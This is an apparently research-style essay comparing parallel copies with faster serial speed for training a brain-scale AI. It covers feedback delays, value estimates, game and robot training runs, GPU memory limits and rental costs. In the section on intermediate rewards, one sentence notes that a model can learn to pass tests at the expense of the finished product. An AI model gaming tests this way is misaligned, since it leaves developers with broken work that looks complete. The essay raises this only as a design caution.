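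Neural networks also tend to need many more updates than twelve. A program could make thousands of updates from each round's results, but only by reusing the same experience. Berner and colleagues tested this kind of reuse during the first week or so of Dota training. Using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the model from becoming competent.

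Cotra thought that transformative AI would probably involve tasks with long delays before feedback. In a passage quoted in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she said it was somewhat unlikely that such a model could learn from tasks that take only one to ten seconds each, because developers may need to select for the same abilities that evolution did. She added that ways around this may or may not work. A brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes assumes might need fewer month-long projects, but each would still take a month at human speed.

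### Getting feedback before the task ends

OpenAI met a smaller version of this problem when it trained a system to play Dota. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and some took up to two hours to finish on the company's computers. Berner and colleagues calculate that if the team had waited for complete games played with the latest parameters, it could have made only one update every two hours. At that rate, the main run's 180 days of actual training would have allowed about 2,200 updates. The final system instead processed a batch roughly every two seconds.

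At first, the copies sent their experience only after a whole game had ended. By then it could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and learning from it was often useless or even harmful. The team therefore had the copies send short pieces of games still in progress. To learn from a piece, the training program needs a way to judge it before anyone knows who will win.

One approach is to reward progress along the way. OpenAI Five received rewards for progress such as collecting resources, as well as for winning. People who knew the game chose these rewards at the start of the project, and Berner and colleagues say the rewards were important for training. For the software project, a model might earn a reward each day for every test its code passes. This works only if the designers know what progress looks like. A model can also learn to pass tests at the expense of the finished product.

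The program can also learn to predict the outcome. A value estimate V is a prediction, from the current situation, of the rewards still to come. Leaving aside any discount for delay, a piece of experience then gets the score:

score = rewards during the piece + V(situation at the end) − V(situation at the start)

If a win counts as one and a loss as zero, and the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.56 during half a minute of play, the actions taken in that half minute immediately score 0.06. In OpenAI's final system, each copy sent in a 34-second segment of play about once a minute. Rudin and colleagues used the same idea with robots. They reset each robot after 20 seconds and added a prediction of the rewards it would have earned if it had kept walking.

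Value estimates depend on evidence about how games or projects end, and only finished ones provide it directly. During the first month of month-long projects, developers have no such evidence unless they have records of earlier projects. The estimates also go out of date as the model improves, since it may learn to rescue situations that used to be hopeless. AlphaStar's designers found that the estimates were much better if, during training only, they included what the opponent could see. In one test, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for those trained without the extra information. A project has no opponent, but developers might still give the estimator other information that the model lacks.

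A third remedy is to start from saved midpoints. Suppose developers have a snapshot of the software project from the start of each day. They can divide a thousand copies into thirty groups of about 33 and assign each group a different day. After one day, their recordings cover the whole month. Since the last group's recordings end with a finished project, the program can use them to estimate the value of the last day's starting point. It can then use that estimate to score the previous day, and so on back to the first. The copies get feedback every day instead of every month.

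Starting copies partway through a project requires snapshots of everything that affects it, which is practical for software but not for a client's opinion of the team. The snapshots also reflect the decisions of whoever produced them. A better model would have left the project in a different state by day five, so it would need a different snapshot for day six. A flaw introduced on day two may surface only on day 25. Copies that start on day ten inherit the flaw, but training can penalize it only if the value estimate reflects the danger in the code as it stands.

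The longest delays over which these methods have clearly worked are much shorter than a month. Berner and colleagues extended a trained Dota model's planning horizon by giving more weight to distant rewards. Its play improved as the horizon grew from three minutes to between six and twelve, though the gains got smaller. A month is 3,600 times as long as twelve minutes. Asynchronous training doesn't shorten such delays, because the slowest attempts still take as long to finish.

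A fast agent would need fewer of these remedies. At a thousand times normal speed, a 45-minute game of Dota ends in 2.7 seconds, not much longer than OpenAI spent on each batch. The program could wait for the result, so no update would have to be hours out of date. Value estimates would still be useful, because the program would have to work out which of the game's roughly 20,000 time steps had won it.

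### When the environment sets the pace

All of this assumes that the environment can run as fast as the agent. In the same post, Byrnes considers the objection that a model might reach human level only by controlling a real robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and talking to people. If those hours also had to happen one after another, even infinitely fast computers could not shorten the training. Thirty thousand hours would take nearly three and a half years without a break.

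A thousand robots whose experience can be pooled would collect the 30,000 hours in 30 hours. One mind running a thousand times faster in one robot would still need three and a half years, because a cup takes just as long to fall from the table. The fast mind could match the copies if it had a thousand robots and attended to each in turn. Collecting physical experience faster therefore requires more robots, and a faster mind helps only by controlling many of them in place of separate copies.

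Adding copies doesn't shorten a process that takes a fixed time. If a laboratory experiment takes two weeks, a thousand laboratories can run a thousand versions at once, but each still gets only 26 rounds a year, and so does a fast agent. The fast agent's only advantage here is more time to think between results. In two weeks, it could do 38 years' worth of studying its earlier data. How much that would help depends on how much it could still learn from the data.

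Adding human partners takes even longer than building more robots. A model that has to learn from long conversations needs a great many willing people, who reply at their own speed. Parallel copies can talk to many of them at once, while a fast agent with one conversation partner spends nearly all its time waiting for replies.

Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that real-world experience will limit training in this way. He expects that a model can learn most of what it needs from videos, books and virtual reality, with comparatively little practice in the physical world at the end. He notes that people who have spent their lives in the real world quickly learn to move around in a virtual one, and he expects learning to transfer in the other direction too.

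Robotics provides some evidence for this. OpenAI (2019) trained a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, then ran the model on a physical hand. Rudin and colleagues taught ANYmal to walk in the same way. They varied the friction of the simulated ground, added noise to the robots' sensors and gave them random pushes, so that the model would cope with conditions the simulator didn't reproduce exactly. They also trained a separate network to imitate the real robot's motors, which are hard to model. But walking and turning a block depend on fairly well-understood physics, and it is harder to simulate how a person might lose patience with a robot after working with it for a month.

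With text and simulators, developers can choose between more copies and faster ones, within the limits of their hardware. OpenAI chose more copies for Dota. It ran the game at about half its normal speed so that it could run slightly more than twice as many games at once, which produced more experience in total. Each game took twice as long, which made late feedback a bigger problem, but the team still considered the slowdown worthwhile.

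### Agents trained in parallel between 2017 and 2021

The best-known successes of parallel training relied on huge numbers of simulated games or robots, but they differed in how they used the copies.

| System | Total experience | Wall-clock time | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess (2017) | 44 million games | 9 hours | about 3 seconds of real time |
| AlphaStar, first version (January 2019) | up to 200 years per agent | 14 days | up to one hour |
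| OpenAI Five (April 2019) | 45,000 years | 10 months | about 45 minutes |
| Walking robots (2021) | about 35 days | under 20 minutes | up to 20 seconds |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network over 700,000 updates. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program. If a game has about 80 moves and each move takes 40 milliseconds, a game lasts 3.2 seconds, and one copy playing all 44 million games one after another would have needed four and a half years. AlphaZero played them in nine hours, which implies that about 4,300 games were in progress at any moment.

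But these copies also played 1,500 times faster than AlphaZero did in its matches against Stockfish, where it had a minute for each move. At a minute per move, each training game would take 80 minutes. Developers could still fit 44 million games into nine hours by running 6.5 million copies, but AlphaZero would go through about 100,000 updates during each game. Because it learned from final results, those games would mostly show how an obsolete version played. AlphaZero is good evidence that copies and speed work well together, but weaker evidence that copies can replace speed.

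In Go, AlphaZero took 165,000 of its 700,000 training updates to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It played 21 million games over the whole run, so it had played about 5 million by that point. That is much closer to the 4 million implied by Cannell's breakdown of AlphaZero's training than to his figure of 40,000.

StarCraft is closer to Cannell's scheme, because the copies seem to have played at about normal speed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported up to 200 years of play per agent in 14 days, about 5,200 times faster than real time. For the stronger version later that year, the speed of each match can be estimated from the methods section of *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each agent in training learned from 16,000 matches at once. The learner processed about 50,000 agent steps a second but used each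 step twice, so about 25,000 were new. Steps were on average 370 milliseconds of game time apart, which gives about 9,000 seconds of new play per second across all the matches. Each match therefore ran at a little over half of normal speed.

At that rate, each agent would have played for about 1,100 years in the 44 days of training. Twelve agents trained at once, for a total of about 13,000 years, far fewer than the 400,000 in Cotra's count. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of the officially ranked human players. So on a game that takes about ten minutes, thousands of copies at roughly normal speed achieved at least a good part of what a speedup in the thousands would have.

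StarCraft training also had a sequence that the copies couldn't skip, because an agent can learn to defeat a strategy only once some other agent is using it. Early in the first version's training, agents favoured risky surprise attacks, which later agents gave up for stronger economies. One player in the later version joined the strongest group on day 20, and newer players completely dominated it five days later. DeepMind never trained a fast agent, so these results don't show how much sooner one would have gone through the same strategies in turn.

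The Dota project used more copies than the others. By OpenAI's count, OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota, which is more than six times the figure in Cotra's report and equal to 1,500 human lifetimes. It gained about 250 years of experience per day, or about 91,000 times real time. Each game ran at half speed, so this implies about 180,000 games at once, if OpenAI counted each game only once. A thousand copies playing at human speed would have needed 45 years to gain the same experience.

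Berner and colleagues also measured how much additional copies sped up training. Multiplying the batch size by eight, with eight times as many machines to play the games and process them, made training about 2.5 times faster early on. OpenAI had expected it to be eight times faster. Under the formula from McCandlish and colleagues, this result implies that no number of copies could have made training more than about 3.2 times faster than it was with the smaller batch. That limit is probably too low for the whole run, because the team didn't tune the step size for each batch size and the benefit seemed to grow as the model became more skilled.

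The walking-robot experiments compare many short histories with fewer long ones more directly. Rudin and colleagues kept the experience per update fixed and varied the number of robots from 128 to 16,384, repeating each test five times. For this experiment they dropped the sequence of levels and made the terrain easier. With a batch of 98,304 time steps, 128 robots each contributed about 15 seconds of walking to an update, while 16,384 robots contributed an eighth of a second each.

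With too many robots, performance dropped sharply because the training method struggled to connect actions with their effects when each robot took fewer than 25 time steps in a row, or half a second. Larger batches allowed more robots before this happened. With too few robots, performance also fell, but slowly. Rudin and colleagues think this is because successive moments of one robot's walk are so alike that they add little. For walking, many short pieces of experience were better than a few long ones, as long as each piece was long enough to include the effects of an action.

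If about 4,000 robots took 25 steps per update for 1,500 updates, each one walked for only twelve and a half minutes of simulated time. Together they accumulated about 35 days of simulated time in under twenty minutes of real time. No robot moved faster than it would in reality, so the time saved came entirely from running copies in parallel. This is the clearest case of copies replacing speed, and it also has the shortest tasks.

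Half-second pieces of experience were long enough for learning about a footstep, and OpenAI's 34-second pieces, with the help of value estimates, were long enough for learning plans that took several minutes. No episode in these projects lasted much more than an hour, and no copy carried memories from one episode into the next.

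## Why hardware runs many copies more easily than one fast agent

OpenAI ran its Dota games at half speed because its machines could then play more than twice as many at once. This trade-off is much steeper for large neural networks. Cannell's fourth premise, which depends on it, is that hardware can run a thousand copies of a brain-sized model but cannot run one such model at a thousand times human speed.

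Testing this requires a figure for human speed. Cannell's time step is 200 milliseconds, so human speed here means five passes through the network per second, and a thousand times human speed means 5,000. A language model makes one pass for each token it writes, and people also read at about five tokens per second.

### Fetching the parameters

A GPU keeps a model's parameters in memory chips next to the processor, because the processor itself can hold only a tiny fraction of them. During each pass, the processor fetches every parameter, overwriting those it has already used to make room, so the next pass has to fetch them all again.

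Each copy of the model uses a fetched parameter in one multiplication and one addition, together called a multiply-add. Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations done per byte fetched. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate the arithmetic intensity that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs to stay busy. At best, the chip does 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second on 8-bit numbers but fetches only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 299 multiply-adds for every byte. One copy with 8-bit parameters supplies only one per byte, which leaves the chip's calculating units idle more than 99% of the time.

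If several copies take their steps together, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip and copies with little to remember. For b copies of a model with N parameters of p bytes each, on a chip that fetches M bytes and does C multiply-adds per second:

time per step = the larger of pN/M and bN/C

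A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters just fits into an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To generate one token for each copy, the chip takes 21 milliseconds to fetch the parameters, which all the copies share, and 0.07 milliseconds per copy to do the arithmetic.

| Copies | Time per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 48 | 480 |
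| 100 | 21 ms | 48 | 4,800 |
| 299 | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 |
| 1,000 | 70 ms | 14 | 14,300 |

Running up to 299 copies takes hardly more time than running one. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding copies slows each one down and the total number of tokens per second stays the same. No copy in any row runs faster than 48 tokens per second, because even a single copy has to wait for all 70 gigabytes to be fetched.

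Actual chips can fall short of their peak fetching speed when running a single copy. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters writing one stream of text, and reports that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak fetching speed, while the much cheaper L4 reached about 81%. The H100 spent most of its time waiting for the computer's main processor to launch each small piece of work, which better software might partly fix.

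### Copies also need memory of their own

The copies share parameters, but each has its own recent history. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token it has read and fetches them again whenever it writes a new token. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that for Llama 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, the stored results for 64,000 tokens take up 15.75 gigabytes. Thirty-two copies with histories of that length need 504 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters take up at 8 bits each.

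Davies and colleagues at Nvidia modelled the highest speeds that various kinds of hardware could reach. Their results for a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 chips show how much the length of the histories matters. Dividing the total output by the speed of each copy gives the numbers of copies below.

| History per copy | One copy alone | As many copies as fit | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
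| 4,000 tokens | 2,100 tokens per second | about 19,600 copies at 42 tokens per second | 390-fold |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,900 tokens per second | about 620 copies at 42 tokens per second | 14-fold |

With short histories, the same chips produce 390 times as much output running many copies as running one agent at full speed. When each copy has a history of 128,000 tokens, the advantage falls to 14 times. A copy reading five tokens per second would reach 128,000 tokens in only about seven hours, and in eleven days it would go through nearly forty times as many.

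Some models store their histories in much less memory. By the same calculations, 32 copies of DeepSeek-V3 with long histories need about 3 gigabytes each beyond the shared parameters, compared with about 31 for Llama 405B. A learner could also move what it remembers into its parameters, as Cannell's copies are supposed to do when they pool what they learn. But if each copy has to keep weeks of detailed memories separate from the others', running a thousand copies is far less efficient than it appears from the first table.

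### Cannell's thousand GPUs

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that a single GPU from 2021 could do the calculations of a brain-sized network at brain speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold one. Developers would therefore need about a thousand GPUs to store the network, and together those GPUs would have enough calculating power to run a thousand copies at brain speed.

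The H100's figures give nearly the same result. Cannell estimates that the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that store about five bits each, or 125 terabytes in total, which would fill the memory of about 1,600 H100s. If each pass uses every synapse once, one H100 can do the arithmetic for five passes per second, which is about human speed, so the 1,600 chips could run about 1,600 copies at that speed. A single copy would leave nearly all of that arithmetic capacity unused, because each chip needs 24 milliseconds to read through its own memory. This limits the copy to 42 passes per second, or about eight times human speed, even if the chips exchange results instantly.

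Moving the data also takes energy. Cannell estimates that reading a brain-sized network once from a GPU's memory takes almost 3 kilojoules. A thousand copies running at five passes per second could share each read, so fetching the data would take about 15 kilowatts in total. One agent running at 5,000 passes per second would need about 15 megawatts for fetching alone, roughly fifteen times the power Cannell allows for the whole thousand-copy system.

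A commenter raised an objection to this on another of Cannell's posts, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, also known as "Love in a Simbox". If a GPU matches the brain's calculating power but has only a three-hundredth of its memory, the commenter asked, why run 300 clones that think different thoughts when the same 300 GPUs could run one mind 300 times faster? Each chip could hold one contiguous piece of the brain, and most signals would stay within a chip because most of the brain's connections are short.

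Cannell answered that the main problem was parameter reuse, not communication between chips. To reach full speed, a GPU has to use each parameter it fetches many times, but one mind taking one step at a time uses each only once. At best, the 300 GPUs would then run one brain at normal speed. Calculations for the H100 give a somewhat higher speed, but nowhere near 300 times normal.

Cannell also claimed, in his argument with Kokotajlo, that a million GPUs would give only a million copies, not a thousandfold speedup. The time needed to fetch the network's weights from memory can't explain this limit on its own. Spread over a million H100s, a brain-sized network takes up 125 megabytes on each, which the chip can read in 37 microseconds, fast enough for 27,000 passes per second. At 5,000 passes per second, the calculating units would be idle 99.9% of the time, but a developer who cared only about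 speed could accept that.

The trouble is that the chips have to combine their results at every layer before they can start on the next, so the depth of the network limits how much splitting it up can help. In Erdil's simple model, for G GPUs connected in a ring and copies few enough that arithmetic doesn't matter:

time per step = 2Lnt(√G − 1) + pN/(GM)

Here L is the number of layers, n the number of times per layer that the GPUs combine results, and t the delay between neighbouring GPUs, about a microsecond. More GPUs shorten the fetching but lengthen the exchanges, so past a certain point adding them makes a single agent slower. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, one H100 would produce 24 tokens per second if it had enough memory, 26 H100s would produce 234, and a hundred would produce only about 160. Erdil concludes that communication delays constrain large-scale systems more than fetching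 does.

In Erdil's model, time per step grows with the square root of the number of parameters for networks of the usual proportions. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a language model with 8 billion parameters, this rule predicts 56 for one with 405 billion, about what the fastest services using Nvidia chips achieved. For a brain-sized network, it predicts 2.5 passes per second, half of human speed. This extrapolation is very long, since the brain-sized network is nearly 400 times as large as any language model Erdil checked. The result still supports Cannell's conclusion, but for a different reason from the one he gave the commenter.

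A more brain-like network might escape this limit by having fewer layers. According to *Brain Efficiency*, each of the brain's steps takes about 10 milliseconds, so a 200-millisecond time step fits only about twenty of them in sequence. A thousandfold speedup would leave 10 microseconds for each. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that eight GPUs in a single machine need about that long to combine their results, and a million GPUs would need longer. The commenter's idea of keeping most signals within a chip could help, but nobody has tried it near this scale.

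### Three ways to keep a chip busy

A GPU reaches full speed only if it can apply each parameter it fetches to many inputs at once. Cannell says developers can draw those inputs from different places, agents or moments, but each choice has a drawback.

A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, applies the same small set of parameters to every part of an image, so parameters fetched once can be used at thousands of positions. Cannell considers this too restrictive for the brain's higher regions, which don't repeat one operation across a picture. Copies of an agent can also share each fetch, but Cannell acknowledges that storing their separate memories takes a lot of space.

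A transformer can process tokens from different moments of a recorded passage in parallel. The chip takes all the tokens through each layer together, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the 96-layer transformer, so it fetches that layer's parameters only once for the passage.

In the earlier example, an H100 could write at most 48 tokens per second for one copy, but it could read up to 14,300 tokens per second of a single text, nearly 3,000 times human speed. Learning from the text takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because training also requires computing gradients. Each H100 could therefore process about 4,800 tokens per second in training, close to a thousand times human speed, although training a model of this size takes the memory of several chips.

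So for a transformer that learns from recorded text, the fourth premise is wrong, at least for models of today's size. Hardware can process one history a thousand times faster than a person would. But the parameters stay the same throughout the passage, so the first page affects how the model reads the second only through the intermediate results it keeps. In this respect, the parts of one text resemble a thousand copies that each contribute to the same batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph similarly describe splitting a text among chips as a form of ordinary batch-splitting with some extra communication.

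An agent can't use this method while it acts, because each word it writes is part of the input for the next. It has to fetch all the parameters again at each step. Davies and colleagues note that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-V3, assigns ten times as many machines to writing its model's answers as to reading users' prompts.

Once an episode is over, a transformer can train on its recording like any other text, learning from every moment at once, so copies are most useful while the agent is acting. A brain-like network gains less from recordings if its later layers feed back into its earlier ones from one moment to the next. It would have to process even a recording in order, and developers would need copies to keep their GPUs busy during that training. Cannell's remark that transformers limit this kind of feedback matters most for the learner he has in mind, since his figure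 of a month depends on what remains to be discovered about the brain.

### Making one agent faster

The most direct way to reduce the fetching is to store each parameter in fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the speed limit for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit parameters at a few tens of tokens per second on any single chip with conventional high-speed memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples that limit, about the same gain as two generations of Nvidia hardware provided.

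Chip designers can also put the memory on the processor. As *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains, Groq divides a language model among many chips that use only their own on-chip memory. Cerebras makes one chip from a whole silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips, and distributes the model's parameters across it. SambaNova combines fast on-chip memory with larger, slower stores.

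On-chip memory is very fast but small. In designs modelled by Davies and colleagues, a chip with conventional memory holds 96 gigabytes and fetches 4 terabytes per second. A chip with only on-chip memory fetches 117 terabytes per second but holds half a gigabyte, while a wafer-sized chip fetches 2,250 terabytes per second and holds 11 gigabytes. Storing Llama 405B at 8 bits would take about 800 of the half-gigabyte chips or 37 wafers, and storing a brain-sized network would take about 11,000 wafers.

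Even with unlimited fetching speed, the time chips spend combining their results would limit how fast one agent can run. Davies and colleagues assume that a large group of chips takes 1.5 microseconds to combine results and does so three times per layer. For a model with 80 layers, this adds up to 0.36 milliseconds per token, which limits one agent to about 2,800 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding instead guesses ahead. A small, fast model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would check recorded text. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models gave it, and replaces the first one it rejects. The resulting text has exactly the same statistics as text the large model writes alone. In effect, the large model processes several steps at once as long as the guesses are accepted.

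If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the small one makes g guesses at a time, Erdil estimates the average number of tokens per pass as:

(1 − αᵍ)/(1 − α)

He found acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for Llama models. At 80%, five guesses give 3.4 tokens per pass, and adding more guesses can never raise that above five. After allowing for the time the small model takes, he estimates that the method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token. The method works best when the next steps are predictable. An agent exploring something new will have more of its guesses rejected, and it can't check guesses about events in the outside world until those events happen.

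Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, reduce the fetching in another way. They divide most of their parameters into groups, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Shopify, which runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, reports that it needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 15 to 20 billion parameters. But Shopify also reports that all 120 billion parameters must be in memory and that fetching them is still the bottleneck.

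This design favours a single agent. If a model uses 1/s of its expert parameters for each token, Erdil expects b copies together to fetch a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ of them. With s = 32, one copy fetches about 3% of the expert parameters, 32 copies fetch 64%, and a hundred fetch nearly all. The 32 copies fetch about twenty times as much as one, whereas in an ordinary model they would share one fetch. Copies still produce more in total, but they don't get their full advantage until there are many more than 32. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, could reach 215 tokens per second on H100s with speculative decoding, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 405B could reach 122 despite having fewer parameters.

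### How much serial speed money can buy in 2026

Developers have begun to sell speed separately. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times its usual output speed, with no change in its abilities. When it launched in February 2026, it cost six times the normal price, or $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison 2026). Anthropic later listed fast output at $80 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and $40 for a model in the Opus 5 series, which is 1.6 times what Opus 4.6 had cost at normal speed.

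Anthropic does not explain how it makes the models faster. Running fewer copies on each group of chips would make them faster, because the copies would exchange less data and fetch fewer histories, and it would also explain the higher price. Energy efficiency falls steeply near the speed limit. In the model by Davies and colleagues, reducing one user's speed on the 70-billion-parameter model by about 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, lets the system produce nearly thirty times as many tokens per watt.

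Anthropic's page gives a ratio but no absolute speed. Build Fast with AI, which publishes guides to AI tools, put Opus 4.7 at about 61 tokens per second in May 2026. This figure is secondhand but gives a rough idea of the scale.

| System | Passes per second | Times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized transformer on GPUs, extrapolated from Erdil | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Opus 4.7 at ordinary speed | 61 | 12 |
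| The same model, 2.5 times faster | 150 | 30 |
| Llama 405B on 128 chips, modelled limit | 750 | 150 |
| Large models with stacked or on-chip memory, modelled limit | 1,500 to 2,800 | 300 to 560 |
| A thousandfold speedup | 5,000 | 1,000 |

On these figures, a customer can buy access to a leading model at about thirty times human speed, roughly 1/33 of the thousandfold speed. Special hardware should be able to reach several hundred times human speed, within a factor of two to four of a thousand. Davies and colleagues think 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter histories or new algorithms that do more in parallel.

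The comparison overstates the fast agent's speed in two ways. One token may be worth much less than 200 milliseconds of human thought, since models often write hundreds of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves in a few seconds. The speeds are also for a trained model that generates text without learning. An agent that learned after every step would have to read its parameters a second time to compute the gradient and then write the new values, roughly tripling the data it moves.

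Network size matters more than either of these. Cannell's network has about 500 times as many parameters as Llama 405B, and for a network that large his premise looks sound on any GPU now available. If a much smaller network can learn as a person does, developers could run an agent several hundred times faster than a person and would need copies only to make up the rest.

Cannell calculates that a brain-sized agent could run a thousand times faster than the brain on about 10 kilowatts if its hardware kept memory and calculation in the same place, as the brain's synapses do. It would give off as much heat per unit of surface as a GPU. Critics have argued that engineers could make such a machine smaller and cool it harder, which would shorten its wires and might make it even faster. Cannell doubts this because a smaller machine has less surface to lose heat through. He expects such hardware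 to arrive only after human-level AI is already running on GPUs.

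## Wall-clock time and cost of each option

A developer who wants a lifetime of experience in 11 days can pay for more copies, more speed, or some of each. These options would all take the same time if copies lost nothing by sharing the work, but the number of chips they need differs by a factor of more than a hundred.

### What copies shorten and what speed shortens

The length of a training run is a product of two factors:

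wall-clock time = number of training steps × time per step

If every copy contributes one stretch of experience to each training step, adding copies reduces the number of steps towards S_min, the number needed with perfect gradients. Raising serial speed shortens each step without changing how many are needed. Once a run is close to S_min steps, a developer can shorten it further only by speeding up the steps or finding a learning method that needs fewer of them.

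Copies can also shorten each training step if the best batch is larger than what one agent supplies between updates. In the earlier estimate for a lifetime of reading, a thousand copies collect a batch in 45 seconds, and 22,000 steps take 11 days. Ten thousand copies would collect the same batch in 4.5 seconds and finish in about a day. Adding copies stops helping once the chips take longer to compute an update than the copies take to gather the experience for it.

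All this assumes that the developer adds hardware along with the copies. On a fixed set of GPUs, a larger batch makes each step longer. Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, therefore choose the batch size by a combined measure:

progress per second = examples processed per second × progress per example

Larger batches often raise the first factor, because they keep the chips busier, but lower the second. In one test, the team trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on eight H100s. With a fixed batch of about 4 million tokens, the model took 47 minutes to reach a given loss. With the team's system, which starts with smaller batches and enlarges them, it reached the same loss in under two minutes. Over longer runs, the system's advantage over the fastest alternative was much smaller, averaging 3.9% to 8.0%. A developer who rents hardware for a thousand copies on the first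 day will probably waste most of it at first, but the early part of training is short.

### One lifetime, four ways

The costs compared here are for running Cannell's brain-sized network, which fills 125 terabytes, on H100s. In March 2026, an H100 rented for $2.35 per hour on a one-year contract, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Cannell allows about one kilowatt of power per GPU.

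The developer needs about 1,600 H100s just to hold the network. A fast agent needs more, because the chips have to read the whole network at every pass. If each H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, then:

H100s needed for reading = passes per second × 125 / 3.35

At human speed (five passes per second), this comes to only 187, so storage determines the number. At 5,000 passes per second, it comes to 187,000.

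| Arrangement | Wall-clock time | H100s | Energy | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at human speed | 30 years | 1,600 | 420 GWh | $990 million |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 11 days | 1,600 | 0.42 GWh | $1 million |
| 30 copies at 33 times human speed | 11 days | 6,200 | 1.6 GWh | $3.8 million |
| One agent at 1,000 times human speed | 11 days | 187,000 | 49 GWh | $115 million |

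For the same amount of work, a single agent at human speed costs a thousand times as much as a thousand copies, because it needs the same chips to hold the network and occupies them for a thousand times as long. The energy figure in the single agent's row is too high, since chips that are mostly idle draw less power. Cannell told Kokotajlo that one instance costs about as much to run as a thousand.

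The fast agent costs over a hundred times as much as the thousand copies. Both do the same arithmetic in 11 days, but the developer has to buy far more reading speed for the fast agent.

Thirty copies at 33 times human speed cost about four times as much as a thousand copies at human speed. But in 11 days of wall-clock time, each faster copy runs for the equivalent of a year at human speed. It could finish a dozen month-long projects in that time if its environment responded fast enough.

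These costs don't include computing gradients. With gradients included, a thousand copies would need about 3,000 H100s and cost nearly $2 million. The faster options would cost about three times the figures in the table if they updated after every pass.

The table also makes a more important assumption, that the chips exchange results instantly. By the extrapolation from Erdil's model, a brain-sized transformer on GPUs would reach only half of human speed. A thousand copies would then take 22 days, or the developer could run 2,000 copies on somewhat more hardware. The two faster options would not be available at any price. But for a network the size of today's language models, customers can already buy roughly thirty times human speed.

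### When copies are less efficient

If a thousand copies are only half as efficient as the fast agent, they take 22 days and cost $2 million. They are still far cheaper than the fast agent, and few developers would pay over $100 million to save 11 days.

Mixed options lose less this way, because thirty copies exceed the critical batch size by much less than a thousand do. The next table applies the formula from McCandlish and colleagues to two cases, where a thousand copies replace either a 500-fold speedup or a hundredfold one. It also includes a mix of 120 copies at about eight times human speed. That is as fast as 1,600 H100s can read the network, so the extra speed adds no cost.

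| Arrangement | No loss | 1,000 copies replace a 500-fold speedup | 1,000 copies replace a hundredfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 11 days, $1.0 million | 22 days, $2.0 million | 110 days, $9.9 million |
| 120 copies at 8 times human speed | 11 days, $1.0 million | 12 days, $1.1 million | 23 days, $2.0 million |
| 30 copies at 33 times human speed | 11 days, $3.8 million | 11 days, $4.0 million | 14 days, $4.8 million |
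| One agent at 1,000 times human speed | 11 days, $115 million | 11 days, $115 million | 11 days, $115 million |

In the last column, thirty faster copies finish in an eighth of the time that a thousand slower copies take, and they cost half as much. A developer would therefore do best to use whatever speed the hardware provides at no extra cost before adding copies. When gradients are included, that speed falls to about five times human speed, and slow communication between chips could eliminate it.

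Developers already combine running parallel copies of a model with splitting each copy across many GPUs. Falcon-180B's developers trained the language model on 4,096 GPUs, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe as 64 groups of 64. Each group held one complete copy of the model and processed its own share of the batch. The GPUs in a group split up the model's layers and also the calculations within each layer.

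### Cannell's prices and the electricity bill

*Brain Efficiency* puts the cost of training at about $1 million, for about 1,000 GPUs over a month or less. For a full month of 730 hours, this comes to $1.37 per GPU-hour. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Cannell said that renting a GPU for a year costs $5,000 on a cheap online marketplace and at least $20,000 for business-grade hardware. At those rates, 57 cents and $2.28 per hour, the month would cost $420,000 or $1.7 million, so his $1 million estimate falls between the two.

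At the contract price of $2.35, a thousand H100s for a month cost $1.7 million. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a GPU rental company, lists hourly prices from $2.20 to $12.29, or $1.6 million to $9 million for the month. So Cannell's estimate is still about right for a developer who can get a good contract. Good contracts have become harder to get, though. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that GPUs for rent without a contract had sold out. In a shortage like this, 187,000 chips would be much harder to find than 1,600.

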